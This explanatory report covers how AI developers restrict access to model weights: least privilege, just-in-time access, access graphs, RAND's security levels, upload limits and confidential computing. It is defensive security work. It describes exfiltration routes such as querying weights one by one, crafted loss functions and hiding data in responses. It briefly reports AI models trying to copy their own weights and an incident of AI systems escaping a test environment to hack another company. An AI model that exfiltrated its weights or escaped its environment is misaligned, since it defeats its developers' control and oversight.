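# Limiting who can reach AI model weights: least privilege and just-in-time access

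## What access to model weights means and why developers limit it

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is stored as files of numbers called weights. A computer adjusts the weights during training until the model does its task well. To answer a question, the computer turns the text into numbers, runs them through a fixed series of calculations with the weights, and turns the result back into text. The layout of those calculations is the model's architecture. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture can run the model, so companies that sell the use of their models usually keep the weights on servers they control and try to limit which people, programs and AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) can reach the weights.

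### Why a copy is enough

A stolen copy of a model's weights is identical to the original, so it works exactly as well, and getting one costs far less than training the model did. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organization RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Somebody who has the weights needs only the architecture and the computing power to run the model. RAND put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, the money that trained GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because many more employees have to know it, and a thief may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

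A developer cannot disable stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password, because the thief can run the model on their own machines and make more copies. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, point out that the model leaves the developer's control entirely. The thief can train away the model's safety measures, and the developer's monitoring no longer applies. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

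Limiting access to weights achieves nothing once the developer has published them, but it matters a good deal for models the public has not seen yet. Delaney and colleagues note that AI companies use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before any release. For example, Anthropic had a version of Claude Mythos Preview in internal use from February 24, 2026, and announced the model on April 7. Staff may also work with variants that lack the usual safety filters.

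A hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters (another word for the weights) takes up 1 terabyte (TB) at two bytes per parameter. Storing each parameter in four bits reduces that to 250 gigabytes (GB), with some loss of quality. Either version fits on a portable drive. At an actual transfer speed of one gigabit per second, the larger version takes about two and a quarter hours to copy over a network and the smaller one about 33 minutes. An engineer could memorize a model's architecture but would have to copy the weights, and either version is still a lot of data to move unnoticed. RAND regards the size of the files as a help to the defender.

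### Five kinds of access

"Access to the weights" can mean five different things, and most jobs need only one or two of them.

The shallowest kind of access is querying, which means sending the model an input and getting its output back. Every customer can do this, and the weights never leave the developer's servers, but each output reveals a little about the weights. RAND cites researchers who used ordinary customer access to recover the embedding matrices of several OpenAI models, the part of the weights that links tokens to the model's internal numbers. It is unclear whether an attacker could extract a whole model this way. Some experts RAND interviewed thought it very easy, and others thought it obviously infeasible.

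Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples, which changes its weights. A customer can often do this without access to the weight files, by uploading examples to the developer's service and then querying the resulting model.

A researcher inside the company is more likely to fine-tune with their own training code, which requires deeper access because the code runs on the same machine as the weights. Once the weights are loaded into memory, that code may be able to read them there, regardless of the file permissions. Sometimes a separate program on the same machine can too. RAND describes a flaw called LeftoverLocals, made public in January 2024, that let a malicious process read another program's data from a graphics chip's memory, possibly including model weights.

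The last two kinds of access are reading the weight files and copying or moving them to another place, such as another data center, a cloud account, or a laptop. On an ordinary computer these two are hard to separate. Copying a file means reading it and then writing it elsewhere, so anyone who can read a file can copy it to any place they can write to. A developer that wants to allow reading but prevent copying has to control where the data can go as well as who can open the file.

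At the invented developer, all 1,000 staff might have reason to query the model, but only the few who move a finished model from the training machines to the public service need to copy it. Weights are well suited to this kind of distinction. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up on protecting research ideas, explains that ideas spread through code, documents, conversations and people's heads, whereas weights are files that sit in well-defined places and are used by people and programs in predictable ways.

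### Least privilege, standing access and effective access

The basic rule for deciding who gets which kind of access is least privilege, one of eight design principles for guarding stored data that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It holds that every user and program should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Mainly, this limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also means fewer privileged programs can interfere with one another, and investigators have fewer to check when they suspect misuse. Saltzer and Schroeder give the military's "need-to-know" rule as an example.

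Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles matter for weights. The first is to deny access by default and permit it only as an exception, because this makes mistakes easier to notice. An engineer who needs the weights and is wrongly locked out will complain the same day, but if a faulty rule lets in someone who doesn't need them, normal work continues and the error may go unnoticed. The second is to prefer locks that need two keys, held by different people, so that one mistake or one act of bad faith is not enough to open them. Its modern form is multi-party authorization, a technical control that blocks an action until at least one other authorized person approves it. They did not regard any of their eight principles as absolute, but treated a violation as a sign of possible trouble and a reason to review the design.

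Saltzer and Schroeder define a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading or writing. Standing access is permission that is always active, whether or not anyone is using it. Just-in-time access is permission that a person activates on request, for a stated purpose, and that expires after a set period. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how this works for administrators of sensitive research systems. The administrator gets a short-lived credential for a limited task, tied to a reason such as a support ticket. The system records everything the administrator does with the privilege and removes it automatically when the period ends.

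Suppose an engineer loads the weights for four hours a week. With standing access, the permission is active for all 168 hours of the week, so someone who steals the account on a Sunday night can use it immediately. With just-in-time access, the thief would first have to request permission, which would leave a record and might be refused.

A list of permissions can also understate what a person is able to do. Saltzer and Schroeder asked whether a user called O'Hara could get at file X in any way. Answering that requires checking O'Hara's permission on the file, whether O'Hara can change the list of people who may open it, whether O'Hara can change who controls that list, and so on up. Security staff now use the term effective access for everything an account can reach, including by indirect routes like these. At the invented developer, an engineer might have no permission to open the weight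 files but be able to edit the training code. The training job has to read the weights, so the engineer could copy them by adding one line that makes the job write them somewhere else as well.

### Dishonest staff, coerced staff and stolen accounts

The computer that guards the weights may be unable to distinguish between an employee who wants to sell them, an employee acting under threat and an outsider with a stolen password, because each sends a request from a valid account. What each of them can take depends on what that account can reach. Saltzer and Schroeder had already identified the biggest complication, which is that the "intruder" may be a legitimate user of the system.

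A current dispute shows how a dishonest employee might take confidential files. OpenAI alleges that a former employee sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts before returning to Apple (Stanciuc, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*, 2026). Apple denies the claims and says its own review found no evidence for them (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts*, 2026). The files were not model weights, and the claims are so far only allegations.

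RAND describes attackers who coerce an employee by first persuading them to do a minor improper favor, such as copying one file, and then threatening to expose them unless they keep cooperating. An attacker can also pose as someone whose cause the employee already supports, so having loyal or idealistic staff protects a company less than it might hope.

As an example of account theft, RAND cites the breach at LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords. The attackers exploited a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years. They installed software that recorded keystrokes, then used the employee's captured password to reach sensitive company material.

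Most defenses work against only some of these people. Background checks, for example, may catch a dishonest applicant but not someone using a stolen password, and a hardware security key stops many password thieves but not the employee who owns the key. Limiting access helps in all of these cases. If every one of the invented developer's 1,000 staff had standing permission to copy the weights, an attacker could bribe, threaten or hack whoever was easiest. If only a few can copy them, and only for a few hours at a time, the attacker has to reach one of those few while their permission is active. The same limits reduce the damage from honest mistakes, which RAND says make up a large part of the risk from insiders. They do not help when an attacker can avoid the guarded system, for example by finding a forgotten copy left over from training.

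The limits also have to cover software. Delaney and colleagues list both human insiders and AI models that try to copy out their own weights as threats. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its AI systems had broken out of a test environment and hacked into another AI company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*).

### RAND's five security levels

How strict the limits should be depends on whom the developer wants to stop, and RAND's 2024 report offers a scale for that. RAND announced the report on May 30, 2024, in the newsletter *One Way to Make AI More Secure*. The report draws mainly on interviews with 32 experts (31, according to its conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at companies building the most capable models, eight in security and six in other roles. Six came from national security agencies and six from the security industry. Four were independent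 AI experts who had worked at leading developers, and two were specialists in insider threats.

RAND sorted attackers into five categories by their people, time, money and existing means. It then listed 38 ways to steal weights, and experts rated how feasible each was for each category, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND placed defenses against each attack in the lowest security level whose matching attackers scored above 1 for that attack, then adjusted the results through further rounds of consultation. The levels therefore rest on informed judgment, and RAND says that not every expert agreed with every recommendation and that its lists of measures are not a complete standard.

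| Level | Attack it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access |
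| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level attackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The definitions are weaker than the table may suggest. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop the attacks in question, but only most of them at SL2 and SL4. For SL5, RAND says only that a system could plausibly be claimed to stop most of them, and in 2024 it judged that level out of reach. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same levels but call them WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", to distinguish them from their own levels for research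 ideas.

RAND's security levels cover insiders only from SL3. Least privilege is on its list of measures from SL1 onward, but RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. The invented developer could meet SL2 in full and still have little protection against one of its own engineers. RAND groups insiders with criminal hackers at SL3 because robust protection against either takes a similar investment, although the measures needed only partly overlap. It adds that reducing the risk from insiders also reduces the risk from outsiders who pose as staff or break into employees' devices. The measures it considers critical include reducing the number of people with authorized access to the weights and giving those who remain software interfaces that make copying difficult.

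## Listing every copy of the weights and every way to reach them

A developer can only limit access to copies it knows about, so the first step is an inventory. In one of the attacks on RAND's list, the thief finds a less well guarded copy outside the main storage system. Staff make some of these copies on purpose, such as backups and researchers' working copies, while others are forgotten leftovers. RAND's examples come from outside AI. Attackers reached Uber's user data through backups in a less secure environment, and in 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street with the airport's confidential security arrangements on it.

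### Finding the copies

RAND considers five environments in which weights need protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, the service offered to the public, and installations that another organization runs. Checking each one should uncover most of the copies.

Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights, so that a crash doesn't wipe out the whole run. If the invented developer trains its 500-billion-parameter model for 90 days and keeps one checkpoint a day, it will have 90 files of at least 1 TB each. The early ones are of little use to a thief, but the last few may be nearly as capable as the finished model, and they will lack its safety training if that comes at the end.

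Researchers create more copies when they put the weights on a server with idle graphics chips, fine-tune them into a new variant, or compress them to fit on fewer chips. A compressed version needs at least as much protection as the original, because it is easier to move and does almost the same job. Versions without safety training need their own entries in the inventory, since they save a thief the work of removing the safeguards.

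Each data center that serves the model needs a copy of the weights, and its machines load further copies into memory. Backup software may copy whole disks automatically, so deleting a file does not necessarily delete its backup. The files of retired models still work, but they are easy to overlook because nobody uses them and the people who stored them may have left.

For each copy, the developer records the model and version, location, format and purpose, who is responsible for it, which key decrypts it, and when to delete it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a similar registry of storage locations. If nobody can give a purpose for a copy, the developer can delete it, which is easier than guarding it.

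Staff will not report copies they have forgotten, so the developer also has to search its storage. It can find exact duplicates of known weights by comparing the digital fingerprints of files. A compressed or fine-tuned version has a different fingerprint, so the search should also look for very large files and file formats commonly used for weights. The search can still miss a copy that someone has encrypted or split into small pieces.

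### Finding the paths to each copy

The most visible way to reach the weights is through storage permissions, which list the accounts that may read the files. This list can be incomplete because some storage services also accept access tokens, strings of characters that give anyone who has them access to the files. RAND cites a 2023 case in which Microsoft accidentally made 38 TB of confidential data public, including passwords and keys, through a token that gave access to more data than intended.

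Access to decryption keys can be controlled separately from access to files, but many cloud services decrypt files automatically for any account with permission to read them. That kind of encryption protects the weights if someone steals a disk, but not if someone steals one of those accounts. If the key has its own permissions, a thief needs access to both the file and the key, and the people who run the key system also belong on the list.

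Training and serving a large model takes a cluster, a pool of machines that work together. Its administrators may be able to start a job under the identity of any program that can read the weights. People with some lesser permissions can use them to gain the same power. Google's *Best practices for GKE RBAC*, a guide to permissions in its hosted version of the cluster software Kubernetes, warns about two of these, "escalate" and "bind". Someone with "escalate" can add permissions they don't hold to a role, and someone with "bind" can assign a role more powerful than their own. Kubernetes' own *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* also tells administrators to understand where people could gain extra privileges this way. Some clusters have been much easier to get into. RAND reports that hundreds of organizations, including Tesla, left their Kubernetes administration consoles open to the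 internet without a password.

Deployment pipelines, the tools that turn source code into running programs, are a way to reach the weights because anyone who can change the code or the pipeline's settings can change what runs next to the weights. In an account of its production systems last updated in June 2024, Google names two main ways into a service, administrative access and the software supply chain, which includes deployment pipelines.

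Debuggers let an engineer pause a running program and read its memory, where the weights may sit unencrypted. Command-line access to the same machine can be just as powerful. Google warns that an account with this access could alter a running task or steal credentials, and it has removed such access for most of its staff.

Administrators of the identity system, which manages accounts, groups and sign-in, can open all the other paths. They can add themselves to the group that reads the weights or reset a reader's sign-in. SpecterOps' *The Clean Source Principle and the Future of Identity Security* (2025) gives the example of a code repository on GitHub. Users and teams hold the repository's permissions, and many of their accounts depend on a company-wide sign-in service, so the repository is only as secure as that service. The procedures for people who have lost a password or security key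 also need a check, because RAND finds that such alternative ways in often get less attention than the main one.

### Effective access as a graph

To combine these paths, the developer can draw effective access as a graph. The points are people, accounts, groups, programs, code repositories and machines, with the weight file at the end. An arrow from A to B means A can become B or change B.

"Can become" means acting with B's identity. At Google, for example, members of a production role (an identity under which programs run) can read the role's data and run code with its authority. "Can change" means altering what B does, as an engineer does by editing the training code. The arrows follow the clean source principle from Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy*, under which whatever controls an object is a security dependency of that object and has to be at least as trustworthy.

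The developer works backwards from the weights:

1. List every account that can read the file, including service accounts, the identities that programs use.
2. Add everyone and everything that can become or change something already on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until a full pass adds nothing new.
4. Count the people.

The process always ends, even when two groups of administrators control each other, because the number of accounts is limited and nothing goes on the list twice. Microsoft notes that such loops are common and that most large organizations have many thousands of these control relationships, which attackers often explore with automated tools. A developer of any size will also need software to build the list.

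Suppose a developer keeps its finished model in a storage bucket, a container for files in a cloud service. Twelve people and the training program have permission to read the bucket. Fifteen cluster administrators, including three of those twelve people, can start jobs under the training program's identity. Ninety engineers, eight of them already counted, write the training code and approve one another's changes. Four other people run the identity system.

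| Path to the weights | People | Already counted | New | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named readers of the bucket | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Cluster administrators | 15 | 3 | 12 | 24 |
| Engineers who write and approve training code | 90 | 8 | 82 | 106 |
| Identity administrators | 4 | 0 | 4 | 110 |

So 110 people can reach the weights, about nine times as many as the bucket's permissions suggest. Of these, 28 are more dangerous because they can do it without anyone else's approval, which Google calls unilateral access. They are the readers, the cluster administrators and the identity administrators. The other 82 need a colleague to approve their change to the code, either as an accomplice or by overlooking one bad line in a long edit. An ordinary graph can't show that two people must act together, so the developer should mark each arrow with the number of people needed to use it.

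That number also has to reflect what people can do in practice. Some code systems have a "force submit" feature that skips the approval, and at SL3 RAND insists that nobody be able to bypass approval this way for security-relevant code. If the 90 engineers could use such a feature, all 110 people would have unilateral access.

The graph also helps the developer decide what to fix first. Removing one reader from the bucket's list lowers the total by at most one, and doesn't lower it at all if that reader is also a cluster administrator. Allowing only code from a ten-person team to run beside the weights would remove most of the 82.

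### RAND's storage rules from SL1 to SL3

RAND's rules for storing weights get stricter at each level, and the early levels leave a lot of room for stray copies. At SL1, the developer encrypts the weights as best it can, gives access only to the relevant groups of employees, and logs which account reached the weights and when. Employees must keep sensitive files on company devices and systems, which still allows a copy on a work laptop.

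RAND's SL2 allows weights to be stored only on servers with built-in access control and encryption, which rules out laptops. The encryption keys must be kept in a key management system, which stores them securely and controls their use. RAND accepts that researchers may still make untracked copies, so the developer must either block copies that break the rules or search its network for them regularly. Searching is the weaker option because a thief may find a copy before the developer does.

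SL2 also widens what counts as a sensitive interaction. The term covers direct access to the weights, code that can access them, and any code or settings that affect the system's security. The 90 engineers in the example would therefore need hardware security keys, and the developer would have to log their work on that code. But RAND lets the whole relevant development team have access at this level, so the total might well stay at 110.

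At SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed locations. Training, research and production may each have their own copy. Making another full copy, for example for a new data center, requires approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. They approve a fixed number of copies, and the developer monitors and records the copying. The machines that store weights must not run less secure applications or serve other organizations.

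RAND already calls centralization critical at SL2, because many other controls depend on it.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes further by placing every system with direct access to the most sensitive weights inside a "weight enclave", an isolated part of the network within a single facility. The enclave covers training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internals. The standard is a first draft aimed at RAND's highest security level. It focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, so it describes what developers might do by 2028 or 2029 more than what they do now.

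### Other systems that need the same treatment

Several other systems need their own list of copies and paths, because someone who controls them may be able to reach the weights or hide a theft. One is the key management system. At SL3, RAND calls for encryption keys to be kept on dedicated machines, like the weights. Another is the logging system, since a thief who can edit logs can erase the evidence. From SL2 on, RAND requires logs that accept new entries but don't let anyone change old ones. The list should also cover software that affects the security of the weights, which can include training code. At SL3, RAND recommends that the developer keep a protected reference copy of this software and frequently compare the running version with it, to detect both malicious and accidental changes.

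Thiergart and colleagues would similarly assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, based on its access to the protected models and to security-critical infrastructure. A position that involves running the key-management system could then get a high level even if the person in it never opens a weight file.

Research findings are much harder to list than copies of the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts to study how to protect "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. A thief can use stolen weights immediately. A stolen insight is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and skill to apply it, but it could improve every model they train afterwards.

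A training method may exist in code on a laptop, in internal documentation and in the memories of a dozen researchers, so it can't be locked up in one place. Some of the most valuable ideas are also very short. Workshop participants said an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Keeping weights off laptops prevents whole categories of theft, but storage rules can't control what researchers remember. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it may be infeasible to isolate insights completely.

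They recommend dividing up knowledge so that each person knows only part of it. At their second level, this is an informal habit of sharing sensitive work only with the teams that need it. The third level adds documented compartments with lists of authorized people, which the identity system enforces. The fourth separates the compartments with encryption, and the fifth bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. AI tools can undermine this separation, for example if a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase reveals one team's work to another. The experts largely agreed that dividing up knowledge is essential, but disagreed about whether the stricter measures justify the harm to research, which often depends on combining ideas from different teams.

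## Replacing direct copying with narrower ways to use the weights

Most work with a model requires a computer to calculate with the weights, but it doesn't require anyone to read them. A tester needs only the model's answers, and an engineer who fine-tunes the model doesn't need to look at individual weights. A developer can therefore remove staff's permission to open the weight files and give them narrower tools that do the calculations.

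From SL3 on, RAND bars even authorized staff from reading the weights directly, because direct access makes copying trivial. All access to any copy must meet at least one of three conditions: staff call only functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, they run any code they like in an environment that lets only a little data out, or they work freely on an isolated network. The security team may reject any of these as too weak, or add others. Many existing tools for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) meet none of the conditions, because they give full access to the weights.

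Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that applications reach the model only through a narrow API, which accepts a fixed set of requests. It also recommends that the developer place defenses against exfiltration at that API.

At the invented developer, the twelve people who can read the storage bucket would lose that permission. Restricting the 90 engineers who write the training code is harder, because the developer also has to limit what their code can do or how much data it can send out.

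### Functions that the security team has reviewed

The public service is the simplest case. It can accept only text and return only tokens or the model's scores for possible next tokens.

For training, RAND suggests two functions, which it would open only to trusted researchers. One runs a forward pass, the calculation that turns an input into an output. The researcher's code sends it embedding vectors, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, and gets back the output of the model's final layer. The code compares this output with the intended output and calculates gradients, which show how a small change in each number in the output would affect the error. The other function, backpropagation, takes the gradients for the final layer, works backwards through the model, and returns the gradients for the inputs. During this step, the server can also calculate how to adjust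 the weights, which never leave it.

Certifying such functions takes more than checking that none of them copies the file. Suppose one function returns a single weight, chosen by its position. A researcher might use it to confirm that a training run changed that weight, and a single weight is worthless to a thief. But a short script could request weight 1, then weight 2, and so on. At a million requests a second, it would collect all 500 billion weights in under six days.

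A function that accepts an arbitrary loss has the same flaw, though it is harder to spot. The loss is the formula that scores how wrong a model is during training, and researchers often want to change it. Most formulas depend on the model's outputs, but some ordinary ones also use the weights, for example to penalize very large values. If the function returns the score, an engineer can submit a formula whose score is the value of weight 1, then another for weight 2. Reviewers therefore have to consider what someone could learn from millions of calls with inputs that nobody would choose for honest work.

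The code behind the functions needs protection too, since anyone who can edit it can make it leak the weights. RAND wants this code to offer only simple forms of access and to use as little outside software as possible. At SL4, RAND also calls for a wait of at least 24 hours between proposing a change and approving it. Otherwise an attacker who had taken over several employees' computers could propose and approve a malicious change overnight. RAND also warns against keeping a separate API that bypasses the restrictions, at least for sufficiently capable models.

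### Any code, with a cap on output

A fixed set of functions can be too rigid for researchers, who often don't know in advance what they will want to calculate. The alternative is to let their code read all the weights but limit how much data can leave. In RAND's example, a server has one connection that only takes in code and data, and another that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 890 bits a second. RAND estimates that a person can read no more than about 100 bits a second, so the limit is well above what one researcher needs for text.

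An output of 400 KB an hour adds up to about 3.5 GB a year. At that rate, copying out the hypothetical developer's 1 TB model would take 285 years, and copying out the 250 GB version with four bits per weight would take 71.

RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 GB a month to use as they like. One account would need 250 months, or about 21 years, to remove the four-bit copy, by which time the model would be long out of date. RAND proposes a hard limit on how many accounts get a quota, for example 50, but 50 accounts together could remove the copy in five months. An attacker who controls the identity system might be able to use all the accounts without bribing 50 people.

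The quota also doesn't fit RAND's other suggestion, which is to keep total output below 1% of the size of the weights per year. For a 1 TB model, that is 10 GB. One account using its full quota would take out 12 GB a year, and 50 accounts would take out 600 GB. Staying within 10 GB would limit each of the 50 to about 17 megabytes (MB) a month. Someone reading at 100 bits a second for 160 working hours a month would get through about 7 MB, so 17 MB might be enough for text, but a researcher who wanted charts or data files could use it up quickly. RAND acknowledges that developers may need new tools to use a quota efficiently and to keep people from using it by accident.

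The calculation should use a size smaller than the file on disk. RAND tells developers to assume four-bit weights even if they store the model at higher precision, because a thief could copy just four bits of each weight. Many models also use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides the model into parts and runs only some of them for each token. A quarter of such a model might be dangerous on its own, and a quarter of the four-bit copy is about 63 GB.

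Thieves may find ways to shrink the weights further, so RAND recommends assuming an effective size of at most a tenth of the model's size in memory, and preferably less. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) supports this caution and describes strict upload limits as one of the most straightforward and effective defenses. For the 1 TB model, a tenth is 100 GB, so a limit of 1% a year would allow 1 GB a year, or about 114 KB an hour. RAND's example of 400 KB an hour would be more than three times that limit.

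| Allowance | Data per year | Time to remove the 1 TB original | Time to remove the 250 GB four-bit copy | Time to remove 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server limited to 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 71 years | 29 years |
| One account with 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 83 years | 21 years | 8 years |
| 50 accounts with 1 GB a month each | 600 GB | 20 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 1% of 1 TB a year | 10 GB | 100 years | 25 years | 10 years |
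| 1% of 100 GB a year | 1 GB | 1,000 years | 250 years | 100 years |

Whatever percentage is chosen, the approach relies on dangerous models being large, and RAND warns that it may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. RAND doubts that 1% of a model's weights would be of any use to a thief, but it isn't certain and says this could change.

### Free use on an isolated network

Some work needs both unrestricted access to the weights and a lot of output. For such work, RAND would let engineers run any code on a computer or network with no outside connection. The developer disables USB, Bluetooth and every other external connection, and makes sure that nobody carries electronic devices in or out of the room.

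People can still leave with what they remember or write down, but that is very little. A page of 3,000 hexadecimal characters (digits and the letters A to F) holds 1.5 KB, so the four-bit copy would fill about 167 million pages. But a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold the same copy, so the arrangement's security depends on the search at the door. RAND considers isolation promising for the most flexible kinds of work, but says it costs more, is harder to scale, and may become less reliable as digital devices get harder to detect.

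At SL5, RAND also limits authorized removals from the room. Several people must review each removal, and the disc or other medium may hold no more than a hundredth of the full weights. The total removed must stay below 50 GB a month. That limit is loose for the 1 TB model, since the four-bit copy could be taken out in five months. The protection comes mainly from the reviewers, who are supposed to approve removals only rarely.

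Full copies are still sometimes necessary under any of these arrangements. Each one must go through RAND's approval procedure for copying separately. The new copies must stay within the same access control system, so staff at a new data center get the same narrow ways of using the weights and no permission to open the files.

### Limits on everything that leaves

RAND's 1% cap at SL3 covers only environments where staff run their own code. At SL4, RAND proposes a cap on the data passing through all continuous connections between the protected machines and the outside, including those that carry answers to customers. The hardware has to enforce the limit, for example with cables that can't carry more than a certain amount of data, so that an attacker who takes over the software can't raise it. RAND suggests a total of 5% of the size of the weights per year, but says the right figure needs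 more research. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, or about 137 MB a day.

Anthropic announced a preliminary version of such limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold its weights, so that security systems can block the traffic if an unusual amount of data starts to leave. Most of the other measures in the document follow established practice at other companies, but Anthropic called this one experimental.

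Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that an attacker would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed, even after breaking into much of the rest of the company. It gave no figure and didn't claim that the limit could already stop a theft. The work of setting limits did help its staff detect and respond to attacks, because Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its systems. It also saw the limits as preparation for moving weights to networks with no outside connection, which it said might eventually be necessary.

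In their SL5 draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues propose weight enclaves that sit inside a larger network cut off from the internet. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and only code that has passed testing and carries an approved digital signature can run inside. The draft bans interactive coding there, so an engineer can't type a command, look at the result and try another, as researchers commonly do. The engineer has to write the program elsewhere and get it tested and signed first.

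To make this bearable, Thiergart and colleagues allow quick experiments outside the enclaves, on the larger network. AI models can write and run research code there, in confined machines with few privileges. The draft also suggests ways to send less data out of an enclave, such as removing the model's written reasoning from its answers or combining many results into a summary. The protected model could send out only a general plan for an experiment and leave the details to a less capable model.

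The draft allows no network connection between enclaves, and any transfer above the output limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. This may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, because the machines constantly exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question. They don't set a number for the output limit, so each developer has to calculate it from the size of its model and the attackers it expects. Like RAND, they assume the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and say the developer needs other controls if it isn't.

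### The dispute over rate limits

The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about limiting output. Some thought it would be extremely useful for preventing theft and would barely affect legitimate use. Others thought it wouldn't work and would severely harm legitimate use. Who is right depends largely on how much data a system has to send out in normal operation.

In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, the AI safety group Redwood Research argued that weights may be much easier to secure than emails or source code because they are so big. A reader objected in the comments that an attacker could hide a small piece of the weights in each of many conversations. At 128 bytes per conversation, a 640 GB model would take more than 40 years to leak at 10 million conversations a month, but only about five months at a billion a month. Someone defended the idea in reply, saying that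 the total outflow from a company's most capable model is reasonably likely to be similar in size to its weights, but conceded that upload limits make sense only if this is true.

A strict limit on output may not be practical for a busy public service. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers a 1 TB model whose service sends out about that much data every day. An attacker who controlled the servers could hide the weights in ordinary responses and extract all of them in about a day. RAND's suggested limit of 5% of the model's size per year would cut that traffic by a factor of more than 7,000.

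The proposed solution is to check the responses. A separate server reruns the model on the same input with the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, and calculates how likely the model was to produce each token. An attacker has to change some of the tokens to hide data in them, and the check flags tokens that a correct run would be unlikely to produce. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, this reduced the share of the traffic that could carry stolen data to less than 0.5%, which would stretch the one-day theft to more than 200 days. By then the developer might well have a better model, although a stolen model with dangerous capabilities would still be dangerous. The check offers no protection if the model itself reveals the weights when it runs correctly.

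Another way to tighten limits is to shrink the legitimate traffic. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out that text is much easier to compress than weights. They used a language model to predict the text and compressed chatbot responses to about a tenth of their size without losing any information. At that ratio, the service that sends out 1 TB a day would still send out 100 GB a day, twice what RAND's 5% allows in a year.

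They also tested a much more drastic design, in which the strongest model never sends out text. A weaker model outside the secure environment writes a response, asks the strongest model ten yes-or-no questions about it, and then revises it. Only the ten answers leave the secure environment, one bit each. The weaker model was Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger one was Claude Opus 4.5. On easier tests, Haiku solved 23% to 72% of the problems that it had first failed and Opus had solved. On harder tests, it solved 7% to 38% of them.

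These results are weaker evidence for the design than they seem. On most of the tests, Haiku did about as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the gain came from checking its work. Opus also had the correct solutions in front of it when it answered, which it wouldn't have in real use. And the tests covered mathematics, science and code, where an answer is right or wrong, so they show little about how well the method would work for advice or creative writing.

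Output limits therefore look much more practical for a model that only the developer's own staff and systems use than for one with millions of customers. The SL5 draft fits this pattern, since the network Thiergart and colleagues describe has no public service on it.

### Confidential computing

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit between machines, but normally not in memory while the model runs. Confidential computing protects them there too by using a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware whose memory can't be accessed by the operating system, its administrators, or the rest of the machine. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that this was the strategic next step for protecting weights, although in 2024 it was not ready for general use on AI chips.

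RAND includes it at SL4, with conditions, because a developer can use the technology and still leave the weights exposed. The hardware has to generate the key for the weights inside the protected environment and keep it there. The hardware may run only code that the developer has specified in advance, audited and signed. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs the response, and it must have no way to output the weights or the key. This could stop the 15 cluster administrators at the invented developer from reading the weights, as long as they can't get their own code signed.

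RAND also requires protection against physical attacks, such as tampering with the chip. Confidential computing on AI chips did not offer this protection in 2024. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues found that the security guarantees of commercial products still excluded such attacks. They also found that Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips rely on a protected environment in the computer's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. A flaw in that processor could therefore expose weights on the AI chip.

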